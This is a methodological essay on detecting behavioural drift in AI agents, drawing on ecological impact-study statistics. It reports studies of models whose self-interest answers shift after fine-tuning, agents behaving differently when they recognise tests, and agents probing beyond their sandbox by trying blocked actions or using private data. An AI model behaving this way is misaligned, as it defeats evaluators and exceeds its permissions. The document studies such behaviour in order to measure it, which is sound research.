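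Some model names are aliases that providers point at new versions over time. For example, deepseek-chat covered ten releases in 19 months. Researchers should therefore request a dated or otherwise fixed version.

A model with public weights can still change if another company runs it. *Silent Updates* notes that Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Groq runs the same weights at an undisclosed precision. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities for a single word fragment. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Faults also occur, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

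Huang's study documents a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers under an identifier that Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. Huang gave the model matched prompts in June and August 2026. With reasoning off, the effect of the answers' printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of swapping "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.273. The size of the fall is uncertain because it comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts, but two larger comparisons gave similar figures. A study with one overall bias score could easily have missed this change.

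The model's use of reasoning changed even more. At the "low" setting, it reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and none in August. At the maximum setting in August, it reasoned before every answer, so neither setting reproduced June's behaviour. Huang could not tell which part of the service had changed.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* provides weaker evidence for a silent update. In its experiment, GPT-4o judged an agent's answers, and the agent adjusted its preferences among 11 answering strategies accordingly. Preferences learned on one kind of task carried over strongly to another in May 2026, but this effect was gone in June. In one direction, it averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly 0 in all eight June runs.

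Exact zeros are suspicious because the experiment picked strategies at random, so even a judge with no preferences should have left some differences between runs. Zeros would make more sense if the preferences had never updated, perhaps because calls to the judge were failing. The calls also went through a reseller, which could have supplied a different model. On 27 June, five runs through another reseller, with the same dated version of GPT-4o, again showed a strong effect (1.25). In one place the paper calls a rerun through this second reseller an official replication, but in another it says that nobody attempted one. If OpenAI changed the model, either it reversed the change within weeks or the change reached only one reseller. A fault at the first reseller or in the experiment's software seems at least as likely.

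Vasilyev's month of ratings contains three more service changes. Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chatbot, and average comment length at least tripled while stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual and wrote longer comments. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal. A study that measured Opus on one of those five days would have recorded drift. Spreading each measurement occasion over several days makes this less likely.

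### Testing the instrument on an unchanged model

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats a set of probes like a laboratory scale, which a technician tests by weighing one object twice and then a known standard. The main set has 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether a model would take more resources, access or influence than its task needs. A separate language model classifies the answers.

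A null test is like weighing the same object twice. Every version of every model answered all the probes twice with nothing changed in between, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 set-ups, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40, about as many as expected by chance. Without this test, a researcher might well report a 3-point difference as drift.

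To work with known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, which changed their weights through further training. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can alter behaviour. Even training on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

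Kaplan also found that the classifier accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and that most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge.

When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the reference model. With reasoning off, the comparison at the 25% dose could have missed a change of more than 5 points, so "no detectable drift" is much weaker evidence there. These bounds don't account for differences between servers, which reached about 3 points in the dose comparisons with reasoning on.

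Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge scores both versions. That holds for a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but other errors don't cancel. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice caught only 77% of known harmful answers, so a real increase of 10 points would appear as roughly 8. It is worse when the error rate depends on the group. The judge that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used raised more false alarms on replies written with memory, enough to make two groups of perfectly safe agents differ by 12 points. A null test can't reveal this because both of its samples come from the same agent, so someone has to check answers from each group by hand.

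### A shift hidden by reasoning

The table shows the change in Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

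With reasoning on, the model's answers showed no detectable shift until 90% of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily. In a separate run at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to cut the shift from 21 points to 5. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer, so the model apparently wasn't planning to misbehave and then covering it up. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the model's original safety training.

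This result makes the change in Sonnet 4.6's reasoning look more serious. Suppose exposed agents have a hidden shift like the one at the 75% dose and their controls don't. While both groups reason, the contrast between them is about −1. If the provider switches off reasoning for both groups on the same day, the contrast drops to about −30. The researchers would see a sudden change in the exposed agents alone and date the drift to the wrong month.

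Kaplan's drift, however, came from fine-tuning, not from accumulated memory. The study's closest test of memory put 100 earlier medical exchanges in the prompt, written as if the model had given the answers itself. Even when all 100 were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score moved by less than 1 point. But Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, the setting that hid the effect of the 75% dose, so the result is weak evidence that a memory of harmful exchanges causes no drift. A study of memory should run its probes with reasoning on and with it off.

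### Agents that remember the probes

People in long-running survey panels sometimes change because of the questions. Someone asked about savings every year may start to save. An agent that stores its probes could change too. After the third mock request to send a price list, the office assistant might have a stored note that price lists need checking, and score better without being any more careful with real contracts. Comparing it with controls that have an empty memory doesn't remove this effect, because the controls keep no record of the probes.

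An agent's memory of the probes could also hide drift, because an agent that finds its January answer in its notes may repeat it in June. When Nicholson fed models their own previous answer along with the next prompt, the answers became more alike in three of four combinations of model and temperature.

Probing read-only copies prevents both problems, provided the copies can't write to a folder or log that the original reads. If the researchers can't copy the agents, they can leave some exposed agents unprobed until the last occasion and compare them with those they probed throughout.

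### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it detects a test. A control cancels this effect only if both groups detect tests equally often and react to them in the same way. Memory could easily make the groups differ, since an agent with months of real orders in its notes can compare a mock order with them.

Suppose purchasing agents ask for approval 95% of the time when they recognise a test and 80% of the time otherwise. Before exposure, both groups recognise 20% of the probes, so both score 83%. If memory raises the exposed agents' recognition to 60%, they score 89%, and memory seems to have made them more careful. Even if memory also makes them ask for approval only 70% of the time in real work and on probes they don't recognise, they still score 85%. If the control group stays at 83%, the contrast is +2 percentage points.

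To check for test recognition, Kaplan had two judge models rate how much each probe looked like a test. The average rating was 6 out of 7. Among the 30 self-interest questions, those that looked more like tests drifted about as much as the others. That is mildly reassuring, but if nearly all the probes look like tests, the ratings vary too little for this comparison to show much.

Kaplan also counted how often the models' reasoning mentioned being tested. The unmodified Qwen's did on 11 to 15% of probes. With 100 correct medical exchanges in the prompt, the figure was 39%, and with 100 harmful ones it was 75%. Kaplan chose the word list for this count after seeing the data, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But they suggest that an agent's stored history can strongly affect how often it suspects it is being tested, and a control can't remove that imbalance.

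This problem may be worse with larger models, since Kaplan cites evidence that they are better at recognising tests. Kaplan also cites the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. But Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

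Researchers can at least count such mentions separately for exposed and control agents on each occasion. Better still, they can build probes from real requests, so that the agents have less to recognise.

### Reference agents and a routine

A reference agent is one that researchers restore from the same snapshot on every occasion. It gains no experience between occasions, so if its score moves by more than the null test allows, something else has changed. One reference agent should use the hosted model under study. Another should run on the researchers' own computer, where no provider can alter it. Together with stored answers, they help locate the change:

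| What changed | Stored answers, rescored | Reference agent on own computer | Reference agent on hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Shift | Shifts | Shifts |
| Probe wording or order | No shift | Shifts | Shifts |
| The hosted model or its settings | No shift | No shift | Shifts |
| Only the exposed agents | No shift | No shift | No shift |

A reference agent with a stored memory can also show whether an update changed how the model uses its notes. Suppose that, between months three and six, an exposed agent's score falls from 88% to 77% and the score of a control with no memory falls from 90% to 85%, a contrast of −6 points. When the researchers rerun the exposed agent's month-three snapshot in month six, it scores 80%, a fall of 8 points. That is 3 points more than the control's fall, so the update made the old notes 3 points more harmful. The notes added since month three account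 for the other 3 points.

The software used to send questions to the model also matters. Huang found that the standard command-line client for Claude added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and 30 tool descriptions to every question, and recommends calling the model directly. Researchers should also read the provider's terms, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking or have clauses that could apply to it.

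A workable routine for a drift study is:

1. Before exposure starts, fix the probes, their wordings and orders, the judge and its scoring prompt. Run everything twice on an unchanged agent.
2. On every occasion, probe read-only copies of the exposed, control and reference agents in random order over several days, with reasoning on and off.
3. Keep every answer. If the judge changes, have the new one rescore all the old answers, and check a sample from each group by hand.
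4. Log the date, the exact model version, the host, the client software and every setting, together with the amount of reasoning the model actually produced.

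## How many agents, occasions and probes a study needs

Putting a great many probes to very few agents is a tempting mistake. Once a firm's probes are running smoothly, adding another thousand takes little extra work, whereas another agent needs months of work before it has a memory worth testing. Ecologists made the equivalent mistake so often that it has a name, pseudoreplication.

### Squares, years and streams

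*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defined pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment has no replicates or the replicates are not statistically independent. It reviewed 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found the error in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used a statistical test.

Schwarz gives an example in which researchers count invertebrates in a stream for five years before a small hydroelectric plant starts up and for five years after. Each year they count the animals in up to five sampling squares. A wet spring would affect every square in the stream that year, so the squares aren't separate evidence of a change between years. Schwarz therefore averages the squares within each year and compares the five yearly averages from before the plant opened with the five from after. Density was about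 20% higher after the opening (p = 0.044). Running the same test on all 45 individual counts, as if they were independent, gives a p-value of about 0.001, which overstates the evidence for a change.

Sampling more squares would have helped a little, by averaging out differences between patches of stream bed. The standard error of the change, the typical size of its random error, was 0.078 on the log scale. Counting every invertebrate in the stream would have reduced it only to about 0.065, because the remaining error comes from real variation from year to year. Sampling for ten years before and ten years after, with the same small number of squares, would have reduced it to about 0.055.

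In a study of agents, each probe corresponds to a square. A thousand probes given to one agent on one afternoon show only how that agent behaved that afternoon. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 probes each to one exposed agent and one control agent, once before exposure and once after. If it treats every answer as independent, it might calculate a standard error of 2.5 points for the contrast. If each agent's tendency also varies across occasions with a standard deviation of about 4 points, the true standard error is 8.4 points.

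### The standard error of the contrast

Lasting differences between agents cancel out of the BACI contrast because researchers compare each agent with its own earlier scores. Two sources of noise remain. An agent's tendency varies between occasions with standard deviation $s_o$, perhaps because the software retrieves a certain note one month and not the next. Its answers also vary within an occasion, with standard deviation $s_e$. For an agent that keeps a rule 80% of the time, $s_e$ is 40 points, because every answer scores either 0 or 100.

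With $m$ agents in each group and $q$ probes per agent, a group's average on one occasion has a variance of $s_o^2/m + s_e^2/(mq)$. Subtracting the control average from the exposed average doubles this. Averaging the differences over $n$ occasions before and $n$ after, then subtracting one average from the other, multiplies the result by $2/n$:

$$\text{variance of the contrast} = \frac{2}{n} \times 2\left(\frac{s_o^2}{m} + \frac{s_e^2}{mq}\right)$$

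With one agent per group, 50 probes, $s_o$ = 4, $s_e$ = 40 and $n$ = 5, the bracket is 16 + 32 = 48, the variance is 38.4 and the standard error is $\sqrt{38.4}$ ≈ 6.2 points.

| Agents per group | Probes per agent, each occasion | Standard error (points) | Effect detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 1 | 500 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 3.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

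A study with 80% power would detect an effect of the stated size in four attempts out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. That multiplier assumes the researchers know how noisy their data are. If they have to estimate the noise from ten differences, the multiplier rises to about 3.2, and the detectable effects become roughly 20, 13, 11 and 6 points.

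The second and fourth designs both use 500 probes per group on each occasion, but spreading them over ten agents halves the standard error. Only the ten-agent design has a good chance of detecting a 6-point effect like the one in the purchasing agents.

The formula assumes that memory changes every exposed agent by the same amount, which makes single-agent studies look more precise than they are. If the true drift varies between agents with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance grows by 25/$m$. The ten-agent standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and the one-agent figure from 6.2 to 8.0. Researchers cannot detect this extra uncertainty in data from one exposed agent, because it shows up only as a difference between agents.

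Researchers can estimate both kinds of noise from the baseline. An agent's scores vary between occasions with a variance of $s_o^2 + s_e^2/q$, so subtracting the part due to answers leaves $s_o^2$. Choosing the smallest effect the study must be able to detect is harder, and Schwarz considers it the most difficult part of planning. Researchers have to make this choice before running the study. For example, a one-agent study with 50 probes that found a contrast of −6 would have a 95% interval from about −18 to +6, which is compatible with both a severe decline and a modest improvement. Calculating the study's power afterwards would add no information.

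### How few occasions can be enough

Osenberg, Schmitt and colleagues (1996), in *Detection of environmental impacts*, point out that the relevant noise in a paired series is the variation over time in the difference between the two sites. The purchasing agents' monthly differences were +2, +1 and +3 before memory was introduced and −3, −5 and −4 after, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each period. The standard error of their contrast is therefore $\sqrt{1/3 + 1/3} \approx 0.8$, and the 95% interval runs from −8.3 to −3.7. If the months are independent, three before and three after were enough to detect the change.

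That calculation also assumes that the noise is roughly bell-shaped, and six numbers are too few to check this. A randomisation test avoids the assumption by randomly relabelling the differences as "before" or "after" and counting how often the resulting contrast is at least as large as the observed one. But six differences can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation like this one gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four occasions on each side there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. A firm that wants to use this test should therefore plan for at least four occasions on each side.

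### When one month resembles the next

Hurlbert also objected to treating dates as replicates. According to Stewart-Oaten and colleagues, he argued that successive samples from one place are so obviously correlated that analysing them as independent is invalid. The same objection applies to repeated measurements of an agent with memory. A careless note the agent writes in month four remains in its memory in months five and six, and lowers its score in all three.

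Suppose the correlation between successive differences is 0.5, between differences two occasions apart 0.25, and so on, halving each time. In the ten-agent design, one difference has a variance of 2 × 4.8 = 9.6. If the differences were independent, the average of five would have a variance of 9.6/5. Correlation multiplies this by

$$1 + 2\,(0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.125 + 0.2 \times 0.0625) \approx 2.2$$

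so each average has a variance of about 4.3. The "before" and "after" averages are also slightly correlated with each other, with a covariance of about 0.7, and this helps because the contrast subtracts one from the other. Its variance is 2 × (4.27 − 0.72) ≈ 7.1, and the standard error is 2.7 points instead of 2.0. The detectable effect rises from 5.5 to about 7.5 points. A test that ignored the correlation would raise false alarms about 15% of the time instead of 5%, and more often still if it estimated the noise from the same few differences.

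A correlation of 0.5 is a severe assumption for this design, because two-thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answers, which doesn't normally carry over to the next month. A correlation that high is more plausible when each agent gets hundreds of probes, because averaging reduces this randomness and leaves the variation that persists.

One remedy is to space the occasions more widely. If doubling the interval lowers the correlation to 0.25, five occasions on each side give a standard error of 2.3, but the study takes twice as long. A study of roughly the original length can fit only three occasions on each side at the wider spacing, which gives a standard error of 2.8. That is slightly worse than with five closely spaced occasions, but it uses 40% fewer probes.

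Another option is to include the correlation in the statistical model. Rassweiler, Okamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the ability of a BACI design to detect impacts*, tested this by adding simulated impacts to long records of 28 species at 23 reef sites off California. Correlation over time greatly increased the rate of false detections, and modelling it solved only part of the problem, even with ten years of data before each impact and five after. A drift study with five occasions on each side would estimate the correlation poorly. Its baseline could also be misleading if researchers clear the agents' memory after every task, because little would carry over between tasks and the correlation may appear only when exposure begins.

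The simplest remedy, which needs several agents, is to subtract each agent's average before exposure from its average after, then compare the ten differences from exposed agents with the ten from controls. Correlation within an agent's record still makes these differences noisier, but the scatter between agents already reflects that noise, so researchers don't need to estimate the correlation. Murtaugh (2007) argues for such simple analyses in general because they are easier to explain, make a study's key units clear and leave less room for mistakes.

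### Tasks that share a memory

Tasks can depend on one another even within a single run. In *AdMem*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared three agents on 707 tasks from eight domains, such as household chores in a text game and online shopping. Each agent went through each domain once, and two of them kept memories from one task to the next. The agent that started every task from scratch solved 388 tasks. The one that saved workflows from its past successes solved 312, and AdMem, which rates its own notes and drops those it stops retrieving, solved 441.

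An ordinary test treats the 707 tasks as separate trials and gives a p-value of 0.00007 for the harm done by saved workflows. This is too small, as an appendix explains, because tasks that share an evolving memory are not independent. One bad note can cause a run of failures in the tasks that follow. The design effect, $D$, is the factor by which the true variance exceeds the variance calculated by assuming independence. With a design effect of 4, 707 tasks provide about as much information as 177 independent ones.

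Wang and colleagues had only one run of each kind, so they couldn't estimate $D$. Instead, they calculated how large it would have to be to make their results non-significant: 4.2 for the harm from saved workflows, and 5.9 for AdMem's gain on a set of planning puzzles, where it solved 46 of 60 and the agent without memory solved 20. They consider a value above 4 implausible, because most of the variation in outcomes would have to depend on a task's position in the sequence.

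That seems too reassuring. If any two tasks in a run of $k$ have a correlation of $r$, the usual formula is

$$D = 1 + (k - 1)\,r$$

For the 60 puzzles, $D$ reaches 5.9 when $r$ is only 0.08. For a run of 88 tasks, the average in this experiment, it reaches 4.2 when $r$ is below 0.04. Correlations this small are easy to miss. To raise $D$ this much, the correlation would have to persist through the whole run, so a bad note that soon fell out of use would raise $D$ less.

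A stricter check treats each domain as one observation. The agent with saved workflows did worse than the one without memory in seven of the eight domains. Its success rate averaged 14.7 percentage points lower across all eight, and a t-test on the eight differences gives a p-value of about 0.03. The same test on AdMem's gains gives about 0.05. The harm from saved workflows is probably real, but the evidence is far weaker than a p-value of 0.00007 would indicate. Wang and colleagues say the right experiment is to repeat the runs with the tasks in different orders. Each run counts as one unit if it starts with an empty memory.

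### The dispute over single pairs

Many firms have one long-serving agent and, at best, one other to compare it with. Murtaugh (2001), in *On Rejection Rates of Paired Intervention Analysis*, tested the paired-series method in that situation on 154 pairs of real ecological records. In 61 of the pairs, neither unit had been disturbed. Murtaugh pretended that an intervention had happened halfway through each of these records and applied a randomisation test at the 5% level. The test should have found an effect in about three of these pairs, but it found one in about twelve (20%). In the other 93 pairs, where one unit had received a real intervention, it found an effect in 30%.

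Adjusting for correlation over time reduced the false alarm rate only to 15%. Murtaugh attributes the false alarms mainly to the assumption that the two units would otherwise have moved exactly in parallel. A test that allowed for unequal movement raised no false alarms, but it found an effect in only 14–15% of the disturbed pairs. Some of those interventions may have had no effect, but simulations also showed that the test has little power.

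The purchasing agents show why. The test estimates how much averages normally vary by using the three that the intervention can't have affected, which are the controls' 90% and 85% and the exposed agents' earlier 92%. Their standard deviation is 3.6 points, so a contrast built from four such averages would have a standard error of about 7, and a contrast of −6 points would be unremarkable. But that spread includes the exposed agents' head start and the fall that both groups shared, both of which the contrast removes.

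Murtaugh concluded that a valid and powerful test is probably impossible without several units, and that researchers with a single pair should rely on graphs, expert judgement and common sense.

In 1996, Stewart-Oaten defended using a single pair of sites by comparing an impact study to asking whether smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer, rather than whether smoking causes cancer in general. Murtaugh quotes this passage and replies that even a conclusion about one case depends on an untestable assumption about how the site would have behaved without the intervention.

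Murtaugh's argument about causes is stronger. Stewart-Oaten's comparison justifies studying a single agent, but a firm deciding whether to clear its assistant's memory needs to know why the gap between two agents changed, and Murtaugh's undisturbed pairs show how often such gaps change for unrelated reasons. The 20% figure is probably too high for a careful study, though, because Murtaugh ran the same test on every pair, including pairs in which only one unit had a strong seasonal cycle. An ecologist who checked whether the units moved in parallel in the earlier data, as Stewart-Oaten and colleagues advise, would have rejected some of those pairs or changed the analysis.

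A firm can repeat Murtaugh's check on its own agents by taking pairs of control agents, pretending that exposure began halfway through their records and counting how often its test finds an effect. If the test finds one much more than 5% of the time, it is too lenient for those agents.

### One agent against several controls

In *On beyond BACI*, Underwood (1994) called it illogical to draw any conclusion from a design with one control location, and proposed comparing the affected site with several controls. The researcher then tests whether the affected site's change is larger than the variation among the controls' changes.

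This suits a deployed agent that nobody can repeat, such as the office assistant after a year of work. Suppose its rate of checking before it sends a document outside the firm falls by 9 points, while the changes in nine control assistants range from −5 to +3 points, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2.7. The contrast is −8 points, with a standard error of $2.7 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/9} \approx 2.9$ and a p-value of about 0.02. If the firm had used only one of the nine as a control, the contrast could have been anywhere from −4 to −12, and the firm could not have told whether that control was typical.

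Ranking the assistants by the size of their fall avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If nothing had happened to the office assistant, it would still have a one in ten chance of showing the largest fall among the ten assistants. The firm needs 19 controls to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

Extra controls can't make up for having only one exposed agent. In the earlier example with 50 probes, going from one control to ten lowers the standard error from 6.2 to 4.6 points, and no number of controls would take it below 4.4.

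Underwood's designs can also detect an impact that changes how much a population varies without changing its long-run average. For example, an assistant that used to check 90% of the time every month might start to alternate between 80% and 100%. The ordinary contrast would be zero, and Schwarz lists changes in variability among those that BACI designs detect poorly. Comparing the assistant's month-to-month spread with that of each control would reveal the change.

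Ecologists disagree about whether a study needs several controls. In a 2001 reply to Underwood, summarised in *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs* (Smokorowski and Randall, 2017), Stewart-Oaten and Bence argued that one good control is enough. They reasoned that ecologists choose a control because it rises and falls with the affected site, not as a random sample of places, so the variation among controls is irrelevant.

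That argument is weaker for agents. Researchers can restore the assistant's first snapshot, make nine copies and let them work without accumulating memories. The spread among the copies directly measures how far this assistant's scores might have moved without the exposure. If the firm kept no early snapshot, it has to rebuild the controls from the original instructions, and choosing them again requires judgement.

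### Nine years on two rivers

Smokorowski and Randall also tested how much a conclusion depends on the length of monitoring. In 2005, a hydroelectric dam on the Magpie River in Ontario began to operate without limits on how quickly it could change the river's flow. Researchers sampled fish and invertebrates there and in the undammed Batchawana River for three years before the change and six years after. The results of comparing the differences between the rivers depended on which later years went into the analysis:

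| Later years included | Invertebrate diversity | Fish biomass |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Fell | No clear change |
| 2008–2010 | No clear change | Fell |
| 2005–2010 | Fell | No clear change |

A study that stopped in 2007 would have reported harm to invertebrates and none to fish. The delay for fish is plausible, since Smokorowski and Randall expected a change in these small fish to take three to five years to appear, which is as long as most of them live. The result for invertebrates is more doubtful. By 2010 their diversity was again higher in the Magpie than in the control river, although the dam was still operating without limits.

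Skipping years could also change the result. In one form of the analysis, sampling in 2005, 2007 and 2009 would have shown a clear effect on the number of invertebrates, while sampling in 2006, 2008 and 2010 would have shown none. Without the control river, no measure showed a clear change. Without the earlier years, a researcher would have seen clearly lower fish diversity in the Magpie and probably blamed the dam, although diversity there had been lower before 2005 as well.

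Pseudoreplication may have caused some of these reversals. Smokorowski and Randall treated eight stretches of each river as independent, on the grounds that small fish don't travel far between them. This gave them as many as 144 fish measurements, but a dry year can affect all eight stretches, and a three-year drought began on both rivers in 2005. By Schwarz's standard, the study has nine yearly differences, three before and six after. When the stretches are tested as if they were independent, an unusual year will sometimes look like an effect of the dam.

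Smokorowski and Randall recommend at least three years of measurements before an intervention and blocks of consecutive years after it. The equivalent for a drift study is to fix the number and dates of the occasions before exposure begins, so that nobody can stop measuring when the result looks convenient. The dates also shouldn't coincide with regular cycles in the agent's work. A firm that probed its office assistant only at the end of each quarter would always find the assistant's memory full of urgent requests.

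### Where to spend the budget

With ten agents per group, five occasions each before and after the impact, and 50 probes, the standard error was 2.0 points. Doubling the probes reduces it to 1.6. Doubling either the agents or the occasions reduces it to 1.4, but adding agents is better in practice because successive occasions provide partly the same information, and only more agents can average out differences in how much each one drifts. Dividing the agents evenly is also best, since Rassweiler and colleagues note that power is highest, other things being equal, when half the sites receive the impact. Splitting the twenty agents into five exposed and fifteen controls would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 2.3.

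Occasions come next, with four on each side as a minimum and more if the study has to show the shape of the drift. Probes come last, but a study can have too few of them. If getting one agent to one occasion costs $c_a$ and one probe costs $c_p$, the most efficient number of probes is

$$q = \frac{s_e}{s_o}\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_p}}$$

With the values used here, $s_e/s_o$ is 10. If a month of an agent's work costs as much as 25 probes, the best number of probes is 50. If it costs as much as 400 probes, the best number is 200, so extra probes are a better use of money than they first appear.

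Adding probes becomes the first priority when an agent's tendency hardly varies between occasions. If $s_o$ were 1 point instead of 4, nearly all the noise would come from the answers, and doubling the probes would help almost as much as doubling the agents and cost much less.

Adding occasions takes priority over adding agents when the question concerns one particular agent, because the firm can only measure that agent more often and add controls. It also takes priority when something affects a whole group at once. Suppose the exposed agents all use one retrieval service and the controls all use another, and each service shifts its group's scores by about 2 points from month to month. With five occasions before the change and five after, these shifts add 3.2 to the variance of the estimated effect however many agents there are, so the standard error can't fall below 1.8 points. More occasions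 would reduce it, as long as the shifts don't persist. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would remove these shared shifts.

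## Following a cohort of agents through their work

Most of the designs so far need someone to decide which agents receive the exposure, which isn't always possible. A firm with 300 assistants already at work may refuse to wipe the memories of half of them for a study. The exposure may also be something that agents do, such as reading files their task doesn't require. In these cases researchers can follow the agents as a cohort, recording what each one does and what happens afterwards.

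Jiang and Colditz argue that assigning a behaviour to an agent can destroy what the study is meant to observe. They write that an agent told to be curious "demonstrates its obedience, not necessarily its curiosity".

Observation gives weaker evidence of cause, though. In *Cohort and Case–Control Studies*, Bashir, Botelho and colleagues (2026) call confounding the central threat to such studies. Confounding occurs when something else influences both the exposure and the outcome. If a firm's sales assistants read more old files than its other assistants and also get more urgent requests, the urgent requests may lead them to break more rules even if reading old files is harmless.

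### Who enters, and when the clock starts

It is safest to enrol every agent the firm starts between two dates, and to begin following each one at its first task. Agents that have already worked for a year are a selected group, because the firm has probably switched off the worst agents that started when they did. Bashir and colleagues describe a study of tooth decay and thiazides, a type of blood pressure drug. Among patients just starting treatment, there was no significant difference between the drug groups. When the analysis included people already taking thiazides, the drugs seemed to cause harm.

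When an agent enters the cohort, researchers record its model version, instructions, tools and memory, preferably in a snapshot. They also check whether it has already shown the outcome behaviour, since a cohort study usually counts new events.

A study can measure follow-up in completed tasks or in elapsed time. Jiang and Colditz chose tasks because models work at different speeds, so two agents may have done very different amounts of work by the end of a week. Elapsed time makes more sense if the suspected cause depends on the calendar, for example if the memory software deletes notes after 30 days. Researchers can log both with almost no extra effort.

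Before the first task, researchers should write down the rules for scoring exposures and outcomes. An exposure should count only if it came before the outcome, which is easy to get wrong when an analyst sorts agents into groups at the end of a study.

### Immortal time

Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) ask whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens a scientist's life in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*. The prize usually comes years after the discovery, and a scientist who dies in between can't become a winner. Winners therefore look long-lived even if the prize has no effect on lifespan. The wait is called immortal time because every winner must have survived it.

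The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose 200 assistants start work, and each month 20% of those still running commit a serious breach and the firm switches them off. Some assistants start using a checklist at the beginning of month two, but it has no effect.

In month one, 40 assistants commit a breach. Of the 160 left, 80 start using the checklist. In month two, 16 of the 80 users and 16 of the 80 non-users commit a breach. An analyst who sorts the assistants by whether they ever used the checklist finds breaches in 16 of 80 users (20%) and 56 of 120 others (47%). The checklist seems to cut the breach rate by more than half, but only because the assistants that committed a breach in month one never had a chance to use it.

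Counting breaches per month of work doesn't help unless each month goes in the right group:

| How the analyst treats the users' first month | Breaches per month, checklist | Breaches per month, no checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as time with the checklist | 16 in 160 (10%) | 56 in 200 (28%) |
| Leaves it out | 16 in 80 (20%) | 56 in 200 (28%) |
| Counts it as time without the checklist | 16 in 80 (20%) | 56 in 280 (20%) |

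Yang and colleagues warn that leaving out the immortal month isn't enough, because the users still had to survive month one to become users, while the comparison group includes every assistant that didn't survive it. Only the analysis in the last row treats each assistant as unexposed until it changes.

### Curiosity and probing in 200 agents

Jiang and Colditz's safety study gave 200 agents the same 18 data-analysis tasks. Each agent began with no history and had a notebook that carried its notes from task to task. The instructions listed the files needed and explained that the other files in the folder were not part of the task, but did not tell the agent to open or avoid those other files.

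The exposure, which Jiang and Colditz call curiosity, was opening one of those unneeded files. The outcome, probing, was going beyond the assigned folder, for example by searching the system, trying something the environment blocked or using private information found there. Fixed rules scored every command. Scores from a separate language model matched those from the rules on more than 98% of tasks, and a human reviewer's scores matched on all 50 tasks in a random sample.

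All 3,600 tasks ran to completion. Curiosity occurred in 23% of them and probing in 18%. The analysis updated each agent's exposure as the agent worked, which avoids immortal time bias. It compared agents that had already been curious in the current task with agents that had never been curious. Agents that had been curious only in earlier tasks formed a separate category, like former smokers in a study of smoking.

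After adjustment for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run, an agent's odds of probing were 1.96 times as high once it had shown curiosity in the same task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing events (interval 5% to 38%).

The order of events doesn't settle whether opening an unneeded file leads an agent to probe. Of the 200 agents, 72 probed, in about nine tasks each, and the rest never did. Probing therefore looks more like a lasting habit of certain agents or models than an occasional accident. Two agents on the same model can also have different notebooks, and a note such as "look around before starting" could lead an agent both to open unneeded files and to probe. If the "former smokers" probed nearly as often as agents that had just opened an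 unneeded file, a lasting tendency would explain the probing better than the act of opening the file. Comparing each agent's curious tasks with its own other tasks would also remove the effect of anything constant about that agent.

Over the 18 tasks, the odds of curiosity fell by 12% per task (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.85 to 0.90). Curiosity occurred in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the rest. Probing stayed between 17% and 19%, with an odds ratio of 0.98 per task (interval 0.95 to 1.01). Jiang and Colditz conclude that the risk would not go away by itself. But the interval does not rule out a large decline, because an odds ratio of 0.95 per task would cut the odds by more than half by task 18.

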